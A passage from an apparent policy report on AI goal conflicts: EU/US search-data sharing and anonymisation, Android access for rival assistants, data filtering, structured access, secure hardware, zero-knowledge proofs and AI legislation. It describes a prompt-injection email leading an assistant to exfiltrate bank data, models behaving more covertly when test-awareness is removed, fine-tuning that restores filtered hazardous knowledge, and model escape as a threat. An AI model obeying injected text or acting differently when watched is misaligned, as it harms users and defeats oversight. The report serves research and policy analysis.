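Only a "qualified competitor" can get the data. It must meet security standards, accept regular audits, show that it plans to invest in competing with Google, and pose no risk to US national security. Companies that might enter the search market can apply, so AI developers such as OpenAI could qualify. A technical committee advises on the security standards and on how Google must protect users before it hands over their data, so much of the decision about what to remove depends on the committee's work.

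Google filed an appeal on 16 January 2026 and was still pursuing it at the end of August.

### Europe's order

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law on very large platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what its users search for, see and click. Google must first anonymise any personal data. It began offering a dataset in March 2024, at up to €9.9 million for three months of data that was on average 4.5 months old. One company signed up and bought only a small sample.

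On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified what Google must offer instead. Chatbots with search functions also qualify to receive the data, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company), although Google had argued that they weren't search engines. Recipients can use the data to find and rank web pages but not to train general-purpose AI models. Google can charge the cost of sharing the data plus a limited return.

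To receive the data, a company must have had at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year. It must also have offered search there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. These rules keep out fake search engines set up to get the data, but they also exclude good start-ups with little money.

Google announced on 29 September that it had appealed against the EU order to share data. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said sharing people's most personal questions without adequate safeguards "would cause irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the court to suspend the order. The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early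 December, and sharing is due to start in January 2027.

### What happens to unusual queries

In its original dataset, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. This threshold protects someone who searches for their own name with an illness, because hardly anyone else will type the same words. But it also removes the rare queries that a small rival most needs.

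Suppose 1 million people each make one search. Each of 100 popular queries is typed by 6,500 people, and each of 17,500 unusual queries by 20 people. The 30-user rule keeps all the popular queries and removes all the unusual ones, which make up 35% of the searches but more than 99% of the different queries.

Suppose a rival handles one search for every 100 that Google does. It would see each popular query about 65 times on its own, but it would probably see fewer than one in five of the unusual queries even once. The rule therefore mostly gives the rival data it already has.

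These figures are invented, but the real ones are similar. Google told the Commission that its thresholds removed 90% to 100% of unique queries and 30% to 40% of search volume. Ted notes that 15% of the queries Google sees each day are new, and that users may abandon a search engine that fails on one query in ten.

The Commission's method tests the parts of a query instead of the whole. Software picks out details such as full names, addresses and phone numbers, then splits the rest into words. Google must drop the query if any part was used by fewer than about 50 users. The query "left-handed oboe repair Ghent" would pass if enough people had used each word, even if the whole query were unique, but a query containing a passport number would fail. This test removes only 10% to 20% of unique queries.

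The other steps also cost rivals something:

| Step | What it protects | What rivals lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove user names, IP addresses and exact times | The link between one person's searches | Full search histories |
| Drop queries containing rare words or details | Secrets such as passport numbers | Typos and unusual names |
| Drop the longest 5% of queries | Private text pasted in by accident | Detailed questions |
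| Put each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same region, language and device type | People with an unusual combination of these | Precise locations, and some queries from small groups |

Google can link up to three searches when a user has refined the same query, which gives rivals back a little of the information the first step removes.

The Commission did not include differential privacy, which adds random noise, in its method. Ted thinks its formal guarantee would be largely incompatible with useful search data. Over 13 months, 80% to 90% of queries are each entered by only one user, so noise that hid the user would usually hide the query too.

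The Commission has measured how much data remains, but not how much the remaining data improves a rival's results, because nobody can measure that until rivals start using it.

### Can people still be identified?

In 2006 the internet company AOL released search logs with users' names replaced by numbers. All of a person's searches carried the same number, so journalists could combine them and identify some of the users. According to Ted, removing this link between a person's searches is the most important step in the Commission's method.

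A single query can still be revealing. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes that a query made entirely of common words can be unique. "Divorce lawyer for mayor's wife Ghent" might pass every test. The mayor's wife may have typed it, but so may a journalist, and the Commission relies partly on such uncertainty.

Google tested an earlier draft of the rules, from April, and said its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries, including some about pregnancy, to named users. The Commission replied that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power over at least two months. It also said Google had picked worst cases and tested the data without the protections that recipients must have in place. The reply gives good reason to doubt that just anyone could identify users within hours, but Google's examples still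 suggested that the draft would expose some people. The Commission later raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000 and removed exact times.

The Commission's own experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. For queries on similar topics in a group of 1,000, they were right as little as 10% of the time. For unrelated queries, they did little better than guessing. They also had a language model propose 30,000 sets of linked queries and checked the five most sensitive by hand. None of the correct sets directly identified anyone.

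Five is a very small sample, even if they were the most worrying five. The experts' report also contained an error that disadvantaged Google. It gave the success rate for very similar queries in groups of 5,000 as 20%, when it was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that didn't affect the findings. Ted helped design and test the method, so a test by people with no stake in the result would be more convincing.

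The Commission accepts that a few people may remain identifiable. If one query in a million revealed who typed it, a billion queries would expose 1,000 searches. Contracts are supposed to deal with this risk by requiring recipients to keep the data in a separate computing environment, log every access, delete the data after 13 months, and never try to identify anyone or link the data to other data. Independent auditors check recipients before they get the data, again within six months, and then at least once a year.

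Google objects that nobody could reliably detect when a recipient broke these promises. Access logs should help catch an employee who goes looking for a neighbour's searches, but not one who happens to recognise a neighbour during normal work.

The Commission and Google also disagree about whom the law protects. The Commission reads the DMA as requiring Google to anonymise the people who search, not the people they search for. If Alice searches for Bob, the data can include Bob's name as long as nobody can tell that Alice typed it. Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, still protects Bob. Google wants the anonymisation to meet the GDPR's standard before any data leaves its servers, without relying on contracts. Wolters Kluwer also thinks the GDPR's standard should apply, and is unsure whether the new rules meet it. The think tank CIPL supports the data sharing but also questions the standard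 in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), so Google's objection isn't just a self-serving reading of the law.

### Opening Android to rival assistants

The European Commission's second decision of 16 July concerns Android, Google's phone operating system. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. The Android part of the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rival AI services. Many of these features are now almost exclusive to Gemini, Google's own assistant. With the user's consent, a rival service could read the screen, listen through the microphone, search data stored by other apps and carry out tasks inside them.

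An assistant that orders dinner has to open the delivery app, read the menu, enter an address and perhaps pay. An attacker who gained control of the assistant could do all of that too.

An attacker may be able to steal data without breaking into the phone. For example, an email could contain hidden text telling your assistant to find your latest bank statement and send it to a stranger. A language model can mistake text it reads for an instruction from its user, a weakness called prompt injection. Android normally keeps apps apart, so the email app can't open a statement in your banking app. An assistant with access to both apps might find the statement and send it.

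Gemini already poses this risk, but the order will extend it to more companies' assistants. It will also eventually let people use several assistants by voice on the same phone. If each assistant had an independent 1% chance per year of leaking a user's data, someone using three would face a risk of about 3% a year.

Google may require rivals to pass a security and privacy certification before they use five of the most sensitive features, including controlling apps and reading the data those apps store. Independent bodies will take part in the certification. Direct access to the microphone and camera is not among the five, so it depends on user consent and the same conditions that apply to Google. That looks like a gap, because people often grant permissions without much thought.

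Most of the changes are due by 1 August 2027. Google has challenged this decision too. Google's *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* argues that the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now do. It also says that AI assistants "already safely access Android's capabilities". But if rivals already had the same access as Gemini, the order would change very little.

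### When is a privacy objection a pretext?

Google has a strong motive to exaggerate the privacy risks of sharing data. Ted notes that Google strongly wants to keep competitors from building good alternatives to its search engine. Wolters Kluwer adds that Google will earn so little from sharing data at cost that it has good reason to delay or to make the data less useful.

Google's behaviour during the Commission's public consultation adds to the suspicion. According to the Commission, the company contacted more than 60 outside parties, and at least 30 of them then made submissions or got in touch, mostly with views similar to Google's. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission called its campaign materials "partial, distorted and biased".

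But a self-interested objection can still be right. Google's comments helped persuade the Commission to hold data back for at least seven days and to remove the web addresses behind advertisements. The Commission also wants its law to work, and rivals want the data, so testing the objection is more useful than arguing about motives.

One test of a company's privacy objection is whether the company can name a safeguard that would satisfy it and still leave rivals with useful data. In May Google proposed replacing each rare query with the most similar common one. Based on one week of Irish data, it estimated that 20% to 30% of unique queries would stay unchanged. The Commission calculated that over 13 months the figure would fall below 10%. The proposal was better than a refusal, but it would still have withheld most of what rivals needed.

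Google did better when it asked for 60 days to develop a new method and 30 days for outsiders to test it. A company using privacy purely as a pretext would have little reason to risk outside testing. But Google made the offer in June, more than two years after the duty took effect and weeks before the Commission's legal deadline. The Commission refused, saying the law allowed no extension. It can still reopen the decision if independent testing shows that the protections don't work, so it should arrange that testing before rivals receive the first data.

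A simpler test for Android is whether Google holds Gemini to the standard it sets for rival assistants. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) warns that certification run by Google gives the company back some discretion over its competitors. An independent laboratory could send the same malicious emails to Gemini and to each rival. If Gemini failed a check that Google used to exclude a rival, Google would have to fix Gemini or drop the check.

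## Can better technical design remove the conflicts?

Anonymised search data and Clio's summaries of conversations ease conflicts by giving each side only part of what it wants. Four more ambitious designs aim to give both sides nearly everything they want: open models that lack dangerous knowledge, supervised access to closed models, secure hardware, and zero-knowledge proofs. Developers already use parts of the first two, but the other two are still at the prototype stage in AI oversight. Each design may end a conflict or may only change who has to be trusted.

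### Open models with gaps in their knowledge

Refusal training is easy to reverse because it leaves hazardous information in the model. If the developer removes hazardous text from the training data, an attacker should have much less to uncover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program searched the training documents for terms linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen". The strictest version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version had a small AI classifier review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

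The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on the missing biology. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens.

That is less protection than it seems. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for such an attack costs less than $100. Suitable text is harder to get. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might take rarer expertise to put together.

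This obstacle disappears where the missing data is public. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Their largest model became clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Fine-tuning it on the removed sequences restored its performance for at most about $80.

Newer methods remove knowledge more precisely or suppress it more strongly, and their developers tested them on medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was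 about 1/30.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the documents and also trained the model at intervals to predict medical text badly. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to make a one-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one, about 20 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. But the model had trained on about 20 billion tokens, so undoing the protection took roughly 0.01% as much text. Predicting medical text that well is also probably easier than answering the expert-written questions in *Deep Ignorance*.

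### When the user supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues also gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question. The models did well, because they lacked the facts but could still use text they were given. Anyone can therefore restore some of what the filter removed, without any training, by giving a filtered model the right papers or a search tool that finds them.

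The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a capable model could combine dozens of papers and explain why an experiment had failed.

A second safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It stopped the models from using the supplied passages, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. A forum post, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that future models will work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The models in these experiments were far too weak to test that.

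Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), an image model trained on real web pictures still produced unsafe images 23.1% of the time after a filter had removed every picture it flagged as unsafe from the training data. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is doubtful that filtering can separate attack skills from defence skills in hacking. Filtering is therefore most promising in biology, where a few months' warning also helps defenders least.

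Some developers already filter training data for this purpose. The training data for two open biology models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, excludes many viruses or viral proteins. Developers of general models often say they filter, but rarely say what they removed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

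Secrecy about the filter can be reasonable. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the documents they had removed, since a ready-made collection of hazardous text would help an attacker. Outsiders can still test whether the filter worked by attacking an open model themselves, so they don't have to take the developer's word for it.

Legitimate users lose the knowledge too. A vaccine laboratory could restore it cheaply by fine-tuning, but so could anybody else with the right data.

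### Removable modules

Modular training tries to keep sensitive knowledge available to users who need it, such as vaccine laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a method called GRAM. It adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of a model. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time or not at all. The developer can later delete the module or switch it on for trusted users. Because each module can be on or off, four modules give 16 possible versions of one model.

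The researchers tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models and took a fifth as much compute to train. The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM also worked better than filtering when labelling was poor. When half the training text had no labels, the filtered model was as capable in the removed subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for the GRAM model.

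The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text on each removed subject, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more text to recover some of the knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the work as preliminary. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will.

In a July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could publish a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories. This would ease the conflict between openness and safety, but somebody would have to decide which laboratories qualify, as with Mythos Preview, and the developer would have to protect the complete model from theft.

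### Studying a closed model under supervision

Structured access lets researchers study a closed model's internals without taking a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why asking the model questions isn't enough. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so questions can reveal failures but can't rule them out. An evaluator who can only ask questions also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, and can't fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that are normally hidden.

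Models that recognise tests make this more urgent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted passages of reasoning where OpenAI's o3 had noticed that it was in a test. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Researchers cannot make that edit through a chat interface.

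Anthropic found something similar inside Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test in 0.8% of cases, but its internal activity showed unwritten signs of this in another 6.5%, which an evaluator reading only the text would miss. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it has an interest in asking for more access, but these figures come from a developer's own analysis.

Casper and colleagues describe two ways to give evaluators access safely. Evaluators can send programs to the developer's servers, which run them on the model and return the results. They can also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors work at nuclear sites. Both carry some risk, because some intermediate results would let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over what evaluators may request.

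Both approaches exist in some form. OpenAI has long let customers fine-tune some closed models through its servers, and evaluators are now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI. But *Frontier AI Auditing* found in January 2026 that most outside evaluators could still only ask questions. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that security concerns not block safety-critical tests and that everyone use the same terms for levels of access.

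Structured access greatly reduces the conflict between scrutiny and security, but it requires the public to trust the evaluators and the evaluators to trust the developer. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Anthropic also backs Goodfire. An assessor that its client might buy, or that its client's rival partly funds, needs stricter rules on independence than a confidentiality agreement provides.

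Evaluators working through a developer's servers also can't be sure they are testing the model customers use. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs both address this.

### Running a secret test on a secret model

Suppose AISI has a secret set of biology questions and a developer has secret weights. If AISI sends the questions, the developer could train on them. Sending the weights to AISI instead would give thieves a second place to steal them from.

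Some chips can encrypt part of a computer's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. AISI and the developer first agree on a test program and inspect it. The chip loads the program and signs a statement containing the program's digital fingerprint. After checking the fingerprint, each side sends its secret in a form that only this program can decrypt. The program runs the test, releases the scores and erases everything else.

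The protection adds little computing time. Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7% on Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Large models hardly slowed down.

Cloud companies already sell this kind of protection for private data, but its use in AI audits is experimental. The nonprofit OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, using the small public model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1. Neither project shows that the method can handle a frontier model spread across many chips.

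The hardware also has weaknesses. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD server chips. The stolen keys also let them defeat Nvidia's protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer would have if it tested its model in its own data centre. A neutral data centre would be safer, but both sides would then have to trust its staff as well as the chipmaker.

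Scores alone can mislead, too. Irregular had to review GLM-5.3's successful runs to discover that it was using memorised code. The test program could send full transcripts to AISI and nobody else, but the developer would then have to trust AISI with its model's reasoning. Secure hardware works best for fixed tests with simple scores, and much less well for open-ended investigations.

### Proving an answer without showing the model

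A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof can show that a particular AI model produced a particular answer while keeping the model's weights secret.

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a secret formula, 13 × income + 29 × savings. Before scoring anyone, the bank publishes a scrambled version of each weight. It divides 2¹³ by 101 and publishes the remainder, 11. It does the same with 2²⁹ and publishes 59. An applicant with an income of 2 and savings of 1 gets a score of 2 × 13 + 29 = 55.

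The applicant can check this without knowing 13 or 29. She calculates 11² × 59 = 7,139, which leaves a remainder of 69 when divided by 101. Dividing 2⁵⁵ by 101 also leaves 69, so the score is right. If the bank had claimed 56, the remainder would have been 37. The check works because 2⁵⁵ equals (2¹³)² × 2²⁹.

With numbers this small, she could find the weights by trial and error. Real systems use very large numbers, add random masking, and can handle the more complicated steps in a neural network. But the score still reveals a little about the formula.

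Proofs for large models are possible but slow. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over about 2,000 tokens. Without a proof, the pass would take about a second or less. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took seconds.

If the cost grows in proportion to model size, a model with 100 times as many parameters would need about 25 chip-hours per pass, or $100 at $4 per chip-hour. A test of 1,000 short questions would cost about $100,000, which a government could afford. A single 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's cyber ranges would need 50,000 passes and cost about $5 million, compared with $85 for running Opus 4.6 without proofs. Proof systems have improved since 2024, so the real costs are probably lower, but they would have to fall enormously before a company could prove every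 answer it gives.

A developer could prove only a random sample of its answers. Suppose it secretly used a different model for 5% of them. If a regulator picked 100 answers at random and demanded proofs, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. At $100 each, the proofs would cost $10,000. The developer would have to record its answers before learning which ones the regulator had picked.

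This design requires the least trust in people because anyone can check the proof, though they still rely on the software being correct. But the developer has to see the questions to run the model, so the design keeps the weights secret but not the test. A proof about an answer also doesn't show what the model learned from. A proof that the developer had filtered out hazardous text would have to cover the training run, which takes vastly more computing than any test. Even with a perfect proof that a particular model gave a dangerous answer, someone else still has to decide whether the developer may keep selling it.

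## What do policy frameworks do when their goals collide?

Even with perfect evidence about a model, someone has to decide how to act, and policy frameworks differ in how much they help. A framework resolves a conflict between goals if it specifies which goal gives way and under what condition. It hides the conflict if it lists both goals without a rule for when they clash. It defers the conflict if it leaves the choice to a later standard, a regulator, a court or a company.

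Audit logs help investigators but expose users. A framework resolves this conflict if it requires logs to be deleted after 30 days unless an investigation is open. It hides the conflict if it requires "adequate records" and respect for users' privacy, and defers it if it requires logs to be kept for as long as the regulator considers appropriate. The 30-day limit may be far too short, but people can at least read the rule and object to it.

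### What the general frameworks say

The OECD's AI principles, which dozens of governments have endorsed, ask for transparency, privacy, security and safety. The text calls the principles "complementary", which comes close to denying that they can conflict. The OECD's commentary on open-weight models links openness to the transparency principle, and some of the resulting risks to the safety principle. It recommends comparing marginal risks but accepts that what counts as a marginal risk may differ between countries and sectors, which leaves governments to resolve the conflict.

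The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI also mostly hides conflicts between its goals. Under the code, developers should report publicly on what their models can do, share information about dangerous capabilities, invest in security, and protect personal data and intellectual property. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" suggest that these goals may clash. But the code does not establish which goal comes first for a developer deciding whether to publish a jailbreak before fixing it.

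NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's voluntary risk management framework, warns that trade-offs "are usually involved". It says that analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but does "not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". That depends on the values at stake, and organisations should settle it in a transparent and justifiable way. The framework therefore leaves the choice to its users. Its closest thing to a priority rule is that risks of death or serious injury "call for the most urgent prioritization". A hospital could use this to decide which risks to work on first, but not how much of its patients' privacy it may give up to reduce them.

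NIST has also put off giving its own advice on trade-offs. Its roadmap for the framework lists such guidance as one of ten top priorities, but more than three years after publishing the framework, NIST still only "intends to investigate" the subject. NIST is now revising the framework. According to the agency's page for the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It isn't clear whether the framework's goal of managing harmful bias will survive. If it doesn't, banks will still face the conflict between privacy and bias testing, even though the framework will no longer contain it.

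In a 2019 post for Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, Binns and Gallo described five possible trade-offs, including the one between privacy and testing for discrimination. They thought another, between accuracy and explainability, might often be a false choice. For the rest, they told organisations to "strike an appropriate balance", which would depend on the setting and the people affected. The regulator's later guidance leaves these decisions to organisations but asks them to record the decisions and make somebody accountable for them.

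The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines go furthest in addressing such conflicts. Under them, developers should acknowledge each trade-off, assess its risk to fundamental rights and document the reasons for their choice. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. This settles a few extreme cases and leaves the rest to the developer. The guidelines are voluntary and don't require anyone to publish the documented reasons.

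In practice, trade-offs can also be left out for lack of time. Prégent and Grinbaum built their training course on the same group's checklist. In its main 90-minute exercise, trainees identify problems, match them to requirements and choose measures. They discuss tensions only if time remains.

### How the laws compare

Laws have to be more specific, because companies need to know what counts as a violation. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the more concrete a proposed regulation is, the more it exposes conflicts between goals.

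| Conflict | Rule | Who decides | What the rule leaves open | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness and misuse (EU) | Open-source models lose their exemption if they pose systemic risk | European Commission | Whether developers may publish the weights of such models | Partly resolves |
| Openness and misuse (US) | Voluntary review before release, reportedly for closed models only | Developers | What happens if an open model is dangerous | Defers |
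| Transparency and security (California) | Developers may redact protected information but must say why | Developers, unless the attorney general objects | How much counts as a trade secret | Partly resolves |
| Transparency and security (EU code) | The AI Office gets full reports, and the public gets summaries where necessary | Developers, with the AI Office able to check | When a summary is necessary | Defers |
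| Bias testing and privacy (EU) | Organisations may use sensitive data if no other data would do | The organisation, subject to regulators | How outsiders can verify the test | Resolves |
| Joint pauses and competition (US law) | Companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition is dangerous | Courts | Whether catastrophic risks are different | Mostly resolves |
| Joint pauses and competition (Schiff–Banks bill) | Competition yields if the exclusive purpose is to reduce a listed risk | The companies, then courts | How long a pause may last | Partly resolves |
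| Competition and privacy (EU) | Google must share search data after anonymising it | European Commission, then courts | How much risk of identification is acceptable | Partly resolves |
| Catching violent users and privacy (US) | No federal duty to report threats of violence | Each provider | When to call the police | Defers |

In six of the nine rows, a company makes the first decision. In some of those rows, an official can overrule the decision, but only after finding out about it.

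A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as focusing on "transparency as the means of ensuring safety". This treats the two goals as mutually supportive, but the law's redaction clause allows for conflicts between them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in several other states have the same core requirement, that developers adopt and publish a safety framework. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, this approach leaves many of the choices to them.

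The US review is voluntary for a political reason. According to the Hoover Institution, President Trump withdrew a more ambitious draft of the June order because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI. His decision ranked two goals more clearly than most of the rules in the table do.

### Proportionality

Many courts, especially in Europe, use a test called proportionality to decide whether a measure that restricts a right is justified. The measure must have a legitimate aim. It must be suitable, meaning it helps achieve that aim, and necessary, meaning no less intrusive measure would work as well. Its benefits must also outweigh the harm to the right.

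Suppose a law made chatbot providers keep every conversation for two years so investigators could look for planned attacks. Preventing attacks is a legitimate aim. Keeping the conversations is suitable because it would let investigators connect requests that look innocent on their own.

Necessity is a problem for the law because providers could instead keep only the conversations that their classifiers flag and delete the rest after 30 days. In the earlier example of 100 million conversations, they would keep about 100,000, or 0.1%. The government could reply that this would be less effective, because investigators would lose dangerous conversations that the classifiers missed and attacks spread over requests too innocent to flag. If the court agreed, it would have to decide whether finding those few cases justified storing 99.9 million other conversations, nearly all of them harmless.

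In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice considered a similar measure, a directive requiring telecoms companies to keep, for between six months and two years, records of who had contacted whom. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records would help, but it struck the directive down because it covered everyone, including people with no link to crime, and put too few limits on access. A similar rule for chatbots would probably be harder to defend in court, since providers would be storing what people said and not just whom they contacted.

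Proportionality has no formula for the final balance, so a judge must decide the hardest part of the conflict. But the judge has to publish reasons and has no commercial interest in the outcome. The six-condition test from medical ethics raises similar questions for AI developers, but the developers answer them themselves.

### Who bears the uncertainty?

Sometimes nobody can tell in time whether a model is dangerous, and the law has to settle whether people can use it in the meantime. That question is the main dispute over a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026.

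Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators.

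Suppose officials think a model has a 5% chance of enabling a $20 billion cyberattack in the next month, and that blocking it for that month would cost the developer and its customers $200 million. The expected damage is $1 billion, so blocking the model is worthwhile, as it would be at any probability above 1%. A judge who wanted proof that the attack was more likely than not would refuse to block it, but another might accept that a well-supported 5% chance is a "risk". The words "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't settle how likely the harm must be. If the government fails to prove its case, the model stays on sale and the public bears the risk.

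The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would make developers bear more of the uncertainty. It would let the Commerce Department suspend a model on its own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to CFO Dive. If the finding was wrong, the developer would lose sales until somebody reversed it.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody ever does. Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse, because the government made it withdraw Fable 5 without publishing the evidence. A court hearing would have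 forced officials to produce some evidence.

Cimino compares the procedure to courts' emergency powers over workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should suspend first and argue later. He adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The draft therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, which knows less than the developer.

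The draft's rules for evaluators make that worse. Evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they check, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode notes that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. A judge would probably do so anyway, since the case would be about that harm, but the wording favours the developer.

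A short suspension would spread the uncertainty more evenly. Officials could block a model for 10 days based on a written finding, and the order would then expire unless a court extended it. In the example, a mistaken 10-day order would cost about $67 million. Fable 5 would have returned after 10 days instead of 18 unless officials had persuaded a judge to extend the order. Officials would have to block an open-weight model before its release.

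Hashim prefers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research to those in the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and has promised to rewrite it. It also says it is open to discussing the rules on blocking.

### How rules can work against other goals

A rule can fail to reduce the harm it targets, or reduce it but undermine another goal. Guha and colleagues look for both problems in disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing.

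Policy frameworks warn that requiring developers to disclose information may lead them to produce less of it. For example, a developer that has to publish every bad test result has a reason to run fewer tests.

Registration lets the government know which models exist, but it may undermine independent evaluation. If the law punished people for using unregistered models, academics might stop studying them. The FRONTIER Act would avoid much of this problem because its public registry would list large frontier developers, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes.

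Licensing could harm safety as well as competition. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research, explains that the burden of licensing could hold back useful safety research by organisations with little money. Setting up a licensing agency and writing its standards would also take months or years.

Auditing is more promising, but it is expensive and depends on auditors being willing to displease their clients. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on whether auditors remained independent of the AI industry.

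Guha and colleagues wrote before most current AI laws took effect, so they can show how rules could backfire but not how often they do. They recommend starting with rules that help the government learn about new risks, such as incident reporting. This is sensible when officials don't yet know which conflicts will be serious.

### Should lawmakers leave the choice for later?

The case for deferral is that a rule fixed today may soon be wrong. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while its predecessor, from about a month earlier, gave them 15 days. An agency can correct a number like that much faster than Congress can. The EU AI Act allows for this by letting the Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk. Waiting also gives engineers time to ease a conflict, perhaps by putting dangerous knowledge in removable modules.

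Anthropic's draft leaves too few decisions to regulators. According to Hashim, it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override many state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argues that a law that overrides state laws should at least create federal rules that can evolve.

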